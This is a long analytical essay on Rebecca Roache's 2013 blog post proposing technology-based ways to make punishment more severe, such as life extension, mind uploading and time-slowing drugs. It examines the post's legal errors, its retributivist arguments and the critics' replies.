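# Rebecca Roache on life extension, mind uploading and punishment

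## The 2013 blog post and the murder case behind it

In August 2013 Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published a short blog post asking whether future technology could make prison sentences more severe. She imagined keeping prisoners alive for centuries, and copying a prisoner's mind on to a computer that would run it fast enough to fit a thousand-year sentence into a working day. Seven months later, after she gave an interview to the online magazine Aeon, newspapers reported the idea, and some described her as a scientist with a team. Roache had to explain that she endorsed none of the methods. The episode involves an old question in the philosophy of law, whether the state should punish people because they deserve it or because punishment does some good. It also involves a dispute over whether philosophers should think through unpleasant technologies before anyone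 can build them.

Roache had come to Oxford in 2006. According to the University of Kent's *Rebecca Roache* profile, she was first a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and then at the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics. The profile doesn't date either job, but she probably held the neuroethics fellowship in August 2013. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Roache* page, her work at the institute dealt with the ethics of human enhancement and new technology, so she was already familiar with the ideas of longer lives and uploaded minds, though she wasn't developing the technology for either.

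The post appeared on Practical Ethics, a blog where Oxford ethicists comment on the news for general readers. Wood (2007), in *new ethics blog announced*, described it as a one-month trial with roughly daily posts by writers from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, the Future of Humanity Institute and a programme on the new biosciences. Roache wrote for it from its first year. The blog's arguments are its contributors' own and do not necessarily reflect the university's views, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *About* page.

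### The sentence

Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old from Coventry, died of a head injury in March 2012 after months of starvation and cruelty at home. On 2 August 2013, at Birmingham Crown Court, Mrs Justice Cox gave his mother, Magdelena Luczak, and his stepfather, Mariusz Krezolek, life sentences for his murder. Each must serve a minimum term of 30 years before the Parole Board can consider release.

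English law fixes life imprisonment as the sentence for murder, so the judge had to decide the minimum term. In her sentencing remarks in *R v Mariusz Krezolek and Magdelena Luczak (T20127199)*, Cox (2013) noted that both sides accepted a starting point of 15 years. She raised it to 30 because of Daniel's age and physical condition, the length of the cruelty, the breach of a parent's trust and the couple's systematic lying to teachers and doctors.

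Roache's post begins with the word "Today", which indicates that she wrote it on the day of the sentencing. It was public by 11 August, when a law blogger made fun of it in *Robot Ethics* (2013).

### The post, step by step

In *Enhanced punishment*, Roache started from the complaint that 30 years was "laughably inadequate". She listed what the law would guarantee the couple in prison, including food, clean cells, exercise, medical care and a way to complain about cruel staff, and contrasted this with what Daniel had been denied. She added that Luczak would be 57 and Krezolek 64 when they were released. Although most of her complaint is about how decent prison conditions are, most of the remedies she went on to suggest involve time.

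Roache first set aside two alternatives. Some people had responded to the case by calling for the return of the death penalty. She did not sympathise, and declined to discuss it because the arguments against it were familiar. Others want to replace retributive punishment, where possible, with restorative justice, which focuses on repairing the harm done by a crime. Roache answered that even opponents of retribution would be reluctant to let this couple go unpunished. She therefore assumed that retributive punishment was appropriate here, and took this to be the mainstream view in UK law and in every other culture she could think of.

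This is the weakest step in the post. A person can want Luczak and Krezolek in prison for reasons other than retribution, such as keeping them away from other children. Roache described retributive punishment as "reactionary punishment, such as imprisonment", which makes anyone who favours prison look like a supporter of retribution. Within days, the blogger behind *Robot Ethics* objected that prison also serves to contain people.

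The post then discussed four technologies. Lifespan enhancement, Roache's term for technology that would let people live in good health for centuries, could extend a life sentence to several hundred years. Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer by scanning and simulating the brain. If the computer ran the mind a million times faster than normal, a prisoner could live through 1,000 years in eight and a half hours. Research on subjective duration, which is how long a period seems to the person living through it, could help designers build prisons where time seems to pass more slowly. Robot prison officers would remove a practical limit on how unpleasant prison can be, because human staff can manage prisoners safely only if the prisoners are fairly content.

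Roache had more faith in some of the four than in others. Uploading would work as a punishment only if someone could show that it moves the prisoner on to the computer, rather than killing the prisoner or making a copy. She had "serious doubts" that philosophers would ever settle this well enough. She mentioned psychoactive drugs in the post only as evidence that people's sense of time can change, and did not propose using one. The time-slowing pill that later made headlines came from her Aeon interview, in a passage that Gizmodo republished.

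Roache closed by saying that technology offers, or will one day offer, ways to punish the worst criminals more severely without inhumane methods or a large overhaul of the law. She wrote that what counts as humane in such cases was debatable and worth debating. She had edited that final paragraph after the first commenter asked how her suggestions could avoid amounting to torture. In her reply, she conceded that the boundary between severe punishment and torture needed examining and that she had not examined it.

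### What the law actually allowed

Roache made two legal mistakes. She called the 30-year minimum the most severe punishment available in the UK, and she wrote that the couple would go free at the end of it. One reader commented that 30 years was "a floor, not a ceiling", because the couple could then apply for parole but might not get it. Roache accepted this correction and added another that someone had already sent her, which was that a court can impose a whole life order. In England and Wales, this is a life sentence with no parole.

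Cox had said explicitly in court that the couple would stay in custody after 30 years if protecting the public required it, and that if they were ever released they would remain on licence for life. The Sentencing Council, which issues the official sentencing guidelines, explains that the authorities can recall a prisoner on licence who seems to be a risk, even if they have committed no new offence.

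It is less clear whether a whole life order was a realistic prospect in this case. The statute made it the normal starting point for murders of exceptionally high seriousness, including the murder of a child involving abduction or a sexual or sadistic motive. Prosecution and defence both worked from the ordinary starting point of 15 years. A judge can go well above a starting point, as Cox did, but nobody in court argued that this case should start from a whole life order.

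In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights also upheld an appeal by three British prisoners against their whole life sentences. McSmith (2014), in *'Life should mean life' for prison sentences despite what Europe decides*, reported that the prime minister, David Cameron, insisted that British courts must keep the power to imprison the worst offenders until they die. One idea for getting round the ruling was to impose 100-year sentences. The Week's *UK considers huge US-style jail terms to avoid 'whole-life' ban* cited a newspaper figure of 49 people then serving whole life terms in England and Wales. So British politicians were already discussing sentences longer than a human life, with no new technology involved.

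The error undermines only part of the post. Roache had suggested that the law had imposed its harshest sentence and that even this was too lenient. The first claim was false, but the error doesn't affect her comparison between prison conditions and Daniel's treatment, which also applies to a whole life prisoner. The judge's wording slightly supports her, because Cox called the minimum term "the punitive period" and tied any detention beyond it to public safety. On that division, the 30 years were the part of the sentence meant as punishment.

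*Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (Davies, 2014), a critical reply on the same blog, got the parole rule right. But it repeated the mistake about the maximum after it had been corrected, describing the couple's sentence as the maximum possible in the UK.

### Retribution, consequences, desert and proportionality

Punishment needs a justification because it involves doing things to people that are normally wrong, such as locking them up or taking their money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* divides the traditional justifications into consequentialist and retributivist ones. Consequentialists justify punishment by its effects, such as deterring other offenders or rehabilitating the person punished. Retribution means punishing someone because they deserve it, not for a later benefit, and retributivists hold that deserved punishment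 is justified in itself. Desert is what a person merits because of what they have done. Proportionality requires the severity of a punishment to match the seriousness of the crime.

A parking offence shows how consequentialist and retributivist views of punishment differ. Suppose a driver keeps blocking the entrance to a clinic, and fines have not stopped her. If two years in prison were what it took to stop her, a consequentialist might in principle favour that sentence, but a careful one would also count the two years the driver loses and would probably decide against it. A retributivist does not need to weigh these effects. On the retributivist view, the driver deserves some penalty because she broke the rule, and the penalty should be small because it must be proportionate to the offence.

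Suppose she has sold the car and moved abroad, and nobody else would ever hear about her last fine. Collecting it wouldn't deter or reform anyone, yet the retributivist still has a reason to collect it. Or suppose the warden cannot find her and fines an innocent driver instead, to warn others on the street. That might deter just as well, but retributivism rules it out because the innocent driver doesn't deserve the fine.

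In *More cyborg justice*, Roache (2014) herself used the examples of serial parking violators and framing innocent people to argue that a system concerned only with consequences would be monstrous. She concluded that consequentialists also rely on desert, at least implicitly. Consequentialists can reply that courts that framed people would eventually be found out, and that the loss of public trust would be a very bad consequence. But on this view, framing someone is wrong because it might be discovered, and few people think that is why it is wrong.

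In practice, most sentences mix the two kinds of aim. When a court makes a vandal scrub off graffiti, the vandal loses some free time, as a retributivist would want, and the wall gets cleaned. Roache gave this example in *The future of punishment*, where she described retribution as a deprivation in proportion to the crime. "Deprivation" is a broad term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* entry notes that some theorists reject the idea that punishment is meant to inflict pain or suffering as such. If they are right, taking away more years of a prisoner's liberty is different from making each year feel worse, and a case for one is not automatically a case for the other. The 2013 post makes suggestions of both kinds without separating them.

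In the post, Roache assumed that retribution was appropriate only for this one case, though her tone suggested more. When a reader pressed her in the comments, she said that she did not advocate an "eye for an eye" approach. By March 2014 she described herself as "certainly not a pure retributivist", meaning someone who thinks retribution is the only aim of punishment, and said she was still undecided about how far she was a retributivist at all.

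### Chronology

- **2 August 2013:** Cox sentences Luczak and Krezolek, and Roache writes her post. Slate later publishes a version of it.
- **The following months:** Roache begins a paper called "Cyborg justice" with two colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Hannah Maslen. The three discuss their ideas at a Uehiro Centre meeting, which a contributor to the blog took up in *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment*.
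- **January 2014:** The journalist Ross Andersen interviews all three for Aeon.
- **13 March 2014:** Aeon publishes the interview as "Hell on Earth", by the date in The Browser's *Browser Daily Newsletter 1259*.
- **Later in March 2014:** The Daily Mail, the Telegraph, the Huffington Post and others run their own versions. By 20 March the Telegraph's story has reached the technology forum Slashdot, through Pickens, in *Time Dilation Drug Could Let Heinous Criminals Serve 1,000 Year Sentences*.
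- **By 26 March 2014:** Roache publishes her clarification, and on the 26th she adds a note to the top of the original post saying that she does not advocate the methods in it.
- **April 2014:** Roache posts a second interview, with a critic named André who writes the blog Rogue Priest.
- **2016:** Oxford University Press reprints the 2013 post in the collection *Philosophers Take On the World*, which Philosophie.ch's *Rebecca Roache* bibliography lists among her works.

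## Whether proportionality calls for harsher sentences

In April 2014, eight months after the post, Roache answered questions from the blogger André and set out the argument she had meant to make. The post had been unclear, Roache admitted, partly because the issue "wasn't clear in my own mind". As numbered premises, the argument is:

1. Punishment should be proportional to the crime.
2. Some crimes, such as torturing and murdering a child, inflict more on the victim than any humane sentence can inflict on the offender.
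3. Technology might make sentences more severe without making them inhumane.
4. Pure retributivists want proportional punishment and have no other aim that could count against the extra severity.
5. So pure retributivists should welcome such technology.

Roache left the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion depends on it. Someone who also cared about rehabilitation might have a reason to prefer a lighter sentence.

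Roache accepted some of this. She argued for the second premise at length. On the first, she thought desert must play a central role in any system of punishment, but she was still working out how much deprivation criminals deserve. She had been less guarded in the Aeon interview. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* quotes her there as saying that some crimes "require a really long period of punishment". In 2013 she had assumed that technology could add severity humanely, but by April 2014 she was no longer sure. Her "initial sense" was that the conclusion follows for pure retributivists, but she denied being one. In a comment under her March clarification, she wrote that she had no interest in making punishment harsher in this way, though she suspected somebody would eventually argue for it.

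### The choice comparison

To support the second premise, Roache asked people to imagine choosing between 30 years in prison and what happened to Daniel Pelka. She suspected that nobody would choose Daniel's fate. She considered the reply that a long sentence makes up in length for what it lacks in intensity. If courts had balanced the two correctly, she argued, people would be torn between the options or would split about evenly. She was still using the comparison years later, asking "Which would you rather?" in an interview for The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*.

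When everyone picks prison over Daniel's fate, that is good evidence that his fate was worse. If the two harms were merely different, some people would pick one and some the other.

The sentence may still be proportionate, because a sentence may not have to be as bad as the crime. Most people would rather lose a television to a burglar than spend a year in prison, so by the even-split standard a year is far too long a sentence for that burglary. The ordinary starting point for murder, 15 years, would be far too short, because nearly everyone would choose it over being murdered, even quickly and painlessly. English courts do not sentence on this basis, and few people would want them to.

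The comparison also leaves out blame. A driver who kills a child through a moment's carelessness may cause the same death as a deliberate killer, and a person choosing between the victim's fate and a prison term would choose the same way in both cases. Yet hardly anyone thinks the two should get the same sentence.

A retributivist can instead treat proportionality as a matter of ranking, so that worse crimes get heavier sentences and the whole scale stays within decent limits. Roache noted that in newer theories of retribution, punishment is a way of conveying censure, and a court can express the strongest censure by imposing the heaviest sentence it has. Ranking alone is not enough, because a country whose heaviest penalty was a month in prison could rank its crimes perfectly, and a month for Daniel's murder would still be absurd. The heaviest sentence therefore has to be severe in absolute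 terms, though this is a much weaker requirement than making it as bad as the crime.

Roache's stronger requirement also weakens her own argument. People would split evenly only if the sentence were so bad that half of them would rather be starved, beaten and killed at the age of four. No humane sentence seems likely to be that bad, with or without new technology. In the comments on the 2013 post, Roache ruled out making prisoners' lives not worth living. Within that limit, technology might bring a sentence closer to the crime in severity, but it could not make the two equal.

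### Wallace's dilemma

David Wallace, a reader who commented on the post, pointed out that if the aim is to make prisoners suffer much more, "whips and racks and branding irons" already exist. The UK doesn't use them because people think it wrong for the state to inflict so much suffering on anyone, even those who inflicted as much themselves. So either the country has already rejected the idea that punishment must match the victim's suffering, which makes the new technology irrelevant, or it should return to that idea, and the old instruments would be enough. He thought that retribution requires only a penalty that is very severe in absolute terms, and that 30 years without liberty is one.

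In her reply, Roache assumed that the harshest current sentences could become more unpleasant without immediately becoming inhumane. She called the space between the harshest current sentences and inhumane ones a "humanity gap" that technology might fill. She would not want anyone to carry out any of her suggestions that turned out, on reflection, to be inhumane.

This is a fair answer to the dilemma as Wallace put it. A retributivist can want punishment to match the crime as closely as humane treatment allows, without endorsing torture. But getting closer to that limit probably doesn't require new technology. A whole life order was already a harsher sentence than the one the couple received. Prisons could also serve duller food. Roache mentioned that some American prisons punish misbehaviour with Nutraloaf, a food designed to be as boring as possible, and have faced legal challenges over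 it. Her co-author Anders Sandberg later conceded much of Wallace's point in a comment on Davies's post. He wrote that in their paper they had toyed with the idea of deliberately making prison worse, but that this seemed hard to justify and didn't require high technology.

Only one proposal in the post, robot prison officers, would change the conditions of a sentence without changing its real or apparent length. Wallace doubted Roache's assumption that the welfare of human staff limits cruelty very much, since human staff have run extremely cruel prisons and still do in many parts of the world.

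Wallace seems right about this, at least for the UK. The decent conditions that Roache complained about are legal entitlements, and prisoners would keep them even if robots guarded the prison. Robots could at most end the extras, such as more television, that officers allow beyond the legal minimum to keep the peace. They might even make prison milder. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw (2021), in *Punishment and the Body*, lists abuse by staff among the harms that prisoners can suffer on top of the intended punishment, and a robot need not be abusive. Davies left the robots out of his critique because the post was too vague about what would change.

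### Whether criminals must suffer at all

André mainly objected that Roache kept asking how much criminals should suffer, and by what means, but hardly ever asked whether they must suffer. He added that many of her critics thought prisons were already too punitive and wanted a system built around rehabilitation.

Roache answered that she was considering the issue as a retributivist would. Whether a deprivation has to involve suffering depends on what counts as suffering, since a curfew or an order to apologise is also a deprivation. As a philosopher, she found rehabilitation less interesting. She had written in March that if only consequences matter, the ethical questions reduce to finding out which methods work.

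That explains her choice of topic, but it doesn't answer the objection. If retributivists are wrong about what punishment is for, a puzzle that arises only for them is no reason to make anyone's sentence harsher. Roache therefore needed to defend desert itself, and she gave several arguments for it.

Roache cited a study which found that people with a certain genotype were more likely to behave antisocially as adults if they had been maltreated as children. If preventing crime were all that mattered, she wrote, social workers could take abused children from their homes, test them for the genotype and imprison for life those who had it. She expected readers to find this abhorrent because the children had done nothing to deserve prison.

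A consequentialist can reply that the genotype only raises the risk, so the policy would ruin many lives to prevent a few crimes. But even if the test were perfectly accurate, locking up a child who has done nothing would still seem wrong, which suggests that Roache is right about how much people care about desert. However, this example and her example of framing an innocent person show only that the state shouldn't punish people who don't deserve it. Someone can accept that and still think the guilty should get no more punishment than it takes to protect the public.

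Roache also suggested that retribution shows more respect for offenders as rational agents, because the state responds to what they did rather than using them as a means to another end. This may be a good reason to base punishment on past conduct, but it gives no reason to prefer a harsher sentence to a milder one. It is also hard to see how slowing someone's sense of time with a drug would respect their rationality.

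Roache also worried that if the state did not satisfy people's desire for retribution, more of them might take revenge themselves, a point she repeated to The Long and Short. But this is an argument about consequences, so a pure retributivist cannot use it. She offered no evidence for it either. If it is true, it justifies only as much severity as it takes to prevent revenge, which may be much less than the harm the crime caused.

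These arguments suit someone who, like Roache, is not a pure retributivist. But they don't establish that a sentence must be as bad as the crime, and the choice comparison depends on that claim.

### "Humane" and "familiar"

By April 2014 Roache also had doubts about the humane limit her argument relies on. She suspected that much of what people mean by "humane" is "familiar", and observed that one common definition of inhumane punishment includes being unusual. But a familiar punishment can be inhumane too. She found it "quite horrifying" that the state can lock people up when they are very young and never let them out alive. In the part of the Aeon interview that Gizmodo Australia republished, she asked whether it might be more humane to tinker with offenders' brains and set them free.

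Belshaw similarly argues against taking prison for granted. He finds it hard to justify accepting prison while rejecting flogging, which is over quickly and is less likely to break up the offender's family or disrupt their career. He suspects that people tolerate prison because it spreads the harm over years and keeps it mostly out of sight.

Still, familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Belshaw himself mentions that birching survived on the Isle of Man until 1976, and it came to seem unacceptable there despite being familiar. People also have good reason to be more wary of a new punishment than of an old one, because nobody knows its long-term effects and no inspector or judge has experience of spotting its abuse.

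If Roache's suspicion is right, the premise that technology could make punishment more severe without making it inhumane is hard to defend, because any new punishment would be inhumane at first and become humane once people got used to it. Roache herself rejected that result, saying that inhumane methods don't become more humane as they become familiar, so she needed another standard of humaneness.

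By then Roache was considering punishments that might replace long sentences. She imagined a drug that would make offenders feel intense empathy for the victim and remorse for the crime. The experience would have to be a morally appropriate response to what they had done, and unpleasant enough for retributivists to consider it comparable to a prison sentence. Offenders might choose between the drug and a long prison term, and victims or their relatives might have a say. She wasn't certain that this would be more humane than prison.

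The drug may not produce remorse at all, because people normally come to feel remorse by understanding what they did. If the drug would make an innocent person feel just as guilty, then the state has imposed the feeling on the offender, and we can learn little from it about what the offender now thinks of the crime. The choice comparison raises another problem, because Roache wanted the drug to be about as bad as prison but had argued that prison was not bad enough for Daniel's murderers. The drug might be a better punishment than prison in other ways, but it would not be more proportional.

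In the comments under Davies's post, Sandberg and Davies looked for a firmer standard. Sandberg asked whether calling a punishment "grossly inhumane" merely reflects a culture's current values or could rest on a principle. He was writing the joint paper's section on implants, and noted that most Western legal systems would not let the state put objects into people's bodies or remove them without consent. One explanation is that the right to one's body is more basic than the right to liberty. But he couldn't see why a retributivist should think this rules out corporal punishment for sufficiently bad crimes.

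He also did not think human dignity settled the matter. Surgery under local anaesthetic to remove a bullet that police need as evidence hardly seems to violate anyone's dignity. If it does, so should decades in prison, which are bound to change a person's body and personality.

Davies was also sceptical about dignity, unless it simply means respect for autonomy, as the bioethicist Ruth Macklin has argued. He suggested that control over one's body is more basic than control over one's surroundings, because people need their bodies to act on any choice they make. He also thought that a general ban on grossly inhumane treatment could be a matter of principle even if its exact content varied between societies. Sandberg agreed that how bad a punishment is changes over time. He wrote that banning someone on parole from the internet might have made sense in the 1980s and 1990s, but now it restricts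 life too much.

Davies's suggestion is a better reason than familiarity for allowing prison but forbidding whipping. It would probably also rule out forcing prisoners to take a time-slowing pill, since the pill acts on the body. But he offered it as an intuition, and a prisoner who will never leave a cell could fairly object that control over their body is worth little there.

### The legal limit on length

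European judges have been more willing to rely on dignity. On 9 July 2013, less than a month before Roache's post, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 16 votes to one that British whole life orders breached the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment, according to its *Whole life orders should include the possibility of review* (2013). In the Human Rights Law Centre's summary, *irreducible life sentences violate human dignity*, the court found that denying life prisoners any prospect of release or review violates their dignity. The court did not object to the length of the sentences. According to BBC News' *Court of Appeal upholds principle of whole-life prison terms*, it accepted that whole life orders could be justified but wanted some way to review them.

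British ministers hoped to exploit that distinction with the 100-year sentences they considered in early 2014. The Week explained that a judge could in principle review and shorten a 100-year term, but that the prisoner would still die in prison. For comparison, it cited Ariel Castro, an Ohio man who had held three women captive and was sentenced to life without parole plus 1,000 years.

The courts soon made the plan unnecessary. The Court of Appeal's *R -v- Ian McLoughlin and R -v- Lee William Newell* (2014) confirmed on 18 February that judges could still impose whole life orders, and the court replaced McLoughlin's 40-year minimum with a whole life order. In January 2017 the European court found no violation in a later British case because, as CGLJ's *ECtHR* (2017) explains, domestic law now required the minister who can release whole life prisoners to respect the European Convention on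 Human Rights.

Parliament has since extended the use of whole life orders. The *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* made a whole life order the starting point for murdering a child with a substantial degree of premeditation or planning. It's uncertain whether this would have covered Daniel's case, because months of cruelty don't necessarily show that a murder was planned. Since 22 March 2026, under the *Sentencing Act 2026*, the same starting point has applied to murdering a probation officer on duty, and to killing a serving or former police, prison or probation officer because of something they did in the job. In September 2025, 74 prisoners were serving whole life terms, according to the government's announcement *Life behind bars for police, prison and probation killers*, compared with 49 in early 2014.

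Sentences for murder may keep rising. On 30 June 2026 the Ministry of Justice said it would raise the starting point for domestic murder. The Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) objected that the ministry was acting before the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had finished its review of homicide. English law in 2026 allows the state to keep some murderers in prison until they die, if there is a real possibility of review, and sets no maximum number of years.

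### Hitler and the "supercrime"

Aeon's Ross Andersen asked Roache whether any crime, such as Hitler's, could justify imprisoning someone forever if medicine could put off death indefinitely. She answered that if punishment has to be proportional, it's difficult to think of a crime that would. Even if Hitler received one life term for every person killed in the Second World War, his sentence would be very long but finite. Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"* reproduces the exchange.

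If the war killed 60 million people and Hitler served a 30-year life term for each of them, his sentence would be 1.8 billion years. Larger finite numbers would make the sentence longer, but never endless. A retributivist who cared about proportionality would have to release him once he had served it. Proportionality can therefore be a reason to stop punishing someone as well as a reason to punish them more.

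The sum is hard to reconcile with the choice comparison. One life term per death makes sense only if a life term is as severe as a death, and most people would much rather serve the life term. By that standard, each of Hitler's millions of terms would be too lenient. Roache was answering an unusual question in an interview and may not have meant the sum as a serious formula, but she can't consistently hold both views of how severe a life term is.

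Roache allowed one possible exception. If someone deliberately set up a physics experiment with a decent chance of creating a black hole that destroyed the planet and all future generations, she could see that as a "supercrime" deserving an eternal sentence. It presumably differs from Hitler's crimes in the number of people who would never get to live. That number could be enormous, but it is also finite unless humanity would otherwise have lasted for ever, so the same multiplication gives another finite sentence. To justify an eternal one, Roache would have to say that ending humanity is wrong for some reason besides the number of victims. Many people think so, but she didn't argue for it in the interview. She would also have to explain why a decent chance of disaster is enough, since someone whose experiment created no black hole would have killed nobody and would still serve longer than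 Hitler.

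## Whether more time means more punishment

No one can yet live long enough to serve a sentence of several centuries. The longest documented human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, and as of 2026 no treatment lets people live in good health for centuries. In her 2013 post, Roache assumed that giving murderers such a treatment would make their sentences harsher, but by the time of the Aeon interview she had found a reason to doubt this.

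### The death-row argument

In the interview excerpt on the blog Afflictor, Roache said she had first thought of extending prisoners' lives because "a lot of people seem to get out of that punishment by dying". Then she noticed that most prisoners on death row in the United States appeal to have their sentences reduced to life imprisonment. They apparently think a short stay in prison followed by death is worse than a long stay. So extending a prisoner's life to lengthen the sentence might make the punishment more lenient.

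Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, called this "convoluted logic". Even if death is worse than a long prison sentence, it doesn't follow that a longer prison sentence is more lenient than a shorter one.

In her March clarification, Roache agreed that a 300-year sentence looks more severe than a 30-year one, but saw the death-row appeals as evidence to the contrary. She wrote that she had meant only that it might not be obvious how a new technology would affect the severity of a punishment. She denied that she had rejected life extension for being too lenient. On Twitter, though, she had directed a critic to the same passage as "where I reject the idea", and leniency is the only objection she raised in that passage.

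Schulman's criticism is right for some prisoners and wrong for others. Suppose Moira commits a murder at 40 and gets a whole life order. Without the treatment, she would die in prison at about 80. With it, she might live to 500, still in prison. The extra 420 years take no freedom from her, because she would otherwise be dead. If she would rather be alive in prison than dead, as most death-row prisoners seem to, she is better off with the treatment.

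Keith serves 30 years and gets out at 70, with about ten years left to live. If the state instead gives him the treatment and a 300-year sentence, he spends those ten years in prison rather than at home, followed by many more years in prison. The death-row appeals are no evidence that he would prefer this, because nobody on death row is choosing between prison and going home.

Roache believed that Luczak and Krezolek would go free after 30 years, which puts them in Keith's position. So her argument doesn't fit the case that first made her think about longer sentences.

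Even for Keith, the longer sentence isn't certain to be worse. The treatment keeps him healthy, so he might leave prison at 340 with centuries of freedom ahead of him, and some people would accept that. But if everyone else gets the treatment anyway, he could have had those centuries after only 30 years in prison, and the 300-year sentence is plainly harsher. In *Methuselah's Third Strike*, published in the Michigan Technology Law Review, Joseph Maher suggests that if prisons paid for anti-ageing treatment while most people still couldn't afford it, some might try to get into prison to receive it.

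Owen Schaefer, the first person to comment on the 2013 post, had made a similar point about death row months before the interview. He added that most people serving life sentences aren't constantly trying to kill themselves, so life extension might benefit the people it was supposed to punish. He thought extra years would harm prisoners only if they were too unpleasant to be worth living, and that deliberately making them that unpleasant would be psychological torture. His test for harm is right for Moira. But Keith's extra years in prison could be worth living and still harm him, because he could have spent some of them free.

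Roache told Schaefer that prisoners' lives should remain worth living, but that the benefit to the worst offenders of living in prison "should not be significantly greater than death". If prisons achieved this, each extra year would benefit Moira only slightly. Adding centuries to her sentence would then make it neither much harsher nor much more lenient, so there would be little point in extending her life as a punishment.

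Davies thought that centuries in prison would make life not worth living, and expected many more prisoners to attempt suicide. Sandberg replied that this was largely an empirical question, and that people usually adapt to bad circumstances better than others expect. Davies said he would change his mind if the evidence went against him.

There is very little evidence on this question. *Aging Out of Criminal Justice* (2025), a book chapter on how 100-year lives would affect American prisons, describes Joe Ligon, who received a life sentence for his part in a crime at 15 and left prison at 82, after 68 years. He survived, but we can't infer from his case how anyone would cope with 500 years. If Davies is right, life extension would be a punishment even for Moira, but only because it would make her life so bad that Roache would reject the punishment.

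### Sentences written for shorter lives

Life extension could also make prisoners serve more time without anyone intending it. American courts sometimes impose terms longer than a human lifetime. *Once we cure aging, what happens to prisoners serving life sentences?* gives the example of Gregory Aaron Gadlin, who began a 967-year sentence in 2013 for 16 robberies and a weapons offence. For now this is effectively a life sentence, but if a treatment arrived in time, he might serve all 967 years.

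Sandberg raised this problem in a comment on the 2013 post. He noted that a retributivist could say a 1,000-year sentence is meant to last 1,000 years, and that prisoners have so far escaped most of it by dying. But he doubted that courts could match punishments to crimes so precisely. He argued that if it is acceptable for a prisoner to miss 970 years of a sentence by dying, equally large changes to its length might be acceptable too.

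The judge's intention seems a better guide. In 2013, a sentence of 967 years would in practice have kept a prisoner inside no longer than a sentence of 100, so a court had little reason to ask whether anyone deserved the other 867. Someone should consider that question before a prisoner has to serve those extra years.

Something like this is already happening on a smaller scale. Roache found papers in medical journals on treating prisoners with pacemakers. *Aging Out of Criminal Justice* notes that the number of American prisoners aged 55 and over grew by 280 per cent between 1999 and 2016, and that life sentences become harsher as lives get longer. This is compatible with the death-row argument because the two use different comparisons. If everyone lives to 500, Moira loses 460 years of freedom instead of 40, so she is much worse off compared with people outside, but she may still be better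 off than if she had died at 80.

Longer lives might make a prison sentence of a fixed length less severe. In *Immortality and Sentencing Law* (2002), Haigh and Bagaric argued that prison punishes people by taking their time, so when people have more time, a sentence must be longer to be equally severe. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *What will jail terms be like when humans can live for centuries?*, they proposed that a ten-year sentence in a community with a life expectancy of 80 should become 15 years when life expectancy reaches 120. Roache asked in her clarification whether sentences should lengthen as lives do, and compared this to how fines have risen as people have become wealthier.

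At that rate, if people lived to 500, the 30-year minimum for Daniel's murder would become 187.5 years. Gizmodo objected that nobody can predict how long a particular prisoner will live, and that 8,000 years in prison would be excessively cruel even for someone who lived to 10,000. For people who never die, the rule would also make every prison sentence endless, however minor the crime, because ten years is an eighth of an 80-year life and an eighth of an endless life is endless.

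To some extent, ten years in prison matters less to someone who has centuries left. But a sentence also takes particular years from a person, and some of the things she would have done in them can't wait. A prisoner who misses ten years of her daughter's childhood, for example, cannot get them back by living to 500.

### Refusing treatment to prisoners

The state could instead refuse to give prisoners life-extending treatment. If Moira would rather be alive, this would be the harsher choice for her. A reader suggested to Roache that withholding widely available treatment would be more punitive. She called the idea interesting but agreed that it was probably inhumane, because it would deny prisoners medical care. She later told a Gizmodo podcast that longer lives would come from a series of cures for problems such as cancer and heart disease. If so, withholding life extension could mean letting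 a prisoner die of a curable cancer.

*Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment* expresses less certainty that refusing prisoners life-extending treatment would be wrong. People who break the law arguably forfeit a significant range of rights, possibly including a right to life-extending technology. This could depend on how widely available the technology was to law-abiding people, and on whether anyone could still distinguish treating an illness from enhancing a healthy person. The post also suggests that going without the treatment might harm prisoners only if it left them with much shorter lives than were normal at the time.

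American law might not entitle prisoners to life-extension therapy at first. Maher explains that prisoners generally have to show that officials were deliberately indifferent to a serious illness or injury, and the US Food and Drug Administration does not class ageing as a disease. A court might see a therapy that adds ten or twenty years as more like a better diet than treatment for an illness. But a prisoner who missed that therapy might die before the next one arrived, so someone serving a long sentence for bank robbery could lose decades of life.

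The forfeiture argument seems weak in a case like this. The court sentenced the bank robber to lose his liberty. If he also dies early because the prison refused him a treatment that everyone outside receives, the state has added an earlier death to his punishment. A retributivist who cares about proportionality should object to that as strongly as anyone.

### The prisoner at 940

Another problem is that the person who committed the crime might no longer exist. HuffPost UK's *In The Future Prisoners Could Be Made To Literally Serve 1,000 Year Sentences* quotes Roache's suggestion in the Aeon interview that someone imprisoned for a crime committed at 40 might "strictly speaking" be an entirely different person at 940. On this view, different people can occupy one body over time as its memories and character change, so the state would at some point be imprisoning somebody who hadn't committed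 the crime.

That may go too far. A woman of 80 may remember little of being 20 and have a very different character, but few people would say she's literally someone else. The prisoner at 940 remembers being 939, when he remembered being 938, and so on back to the crime, and perhaps that chain is enough to make him the same person who committed it.

Even so, he might deserve less punishment than he did at 40. If he no longer remembers the crime and has none of the traits that led him to commit it, it's hard to see what another century in prison would punish him for. A consequentialist could still justify keeping him there because it deters others, but a pure retributivist couldn't. This would also limit the sentence that Roache imagined for Hitler, because long before 1.8 billion years had passed, the prisoner might share none of Hitler's memories or traits.

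Roache told André that centuries in prison might also make it possible to reform people whom experts now consider beyond reform, such as 80-year-old psychopathic serial killers. But she asked whether it would be fair to imprison someone for that long on the off chance of reforming them, and worried that the punishment might be disproportionate.

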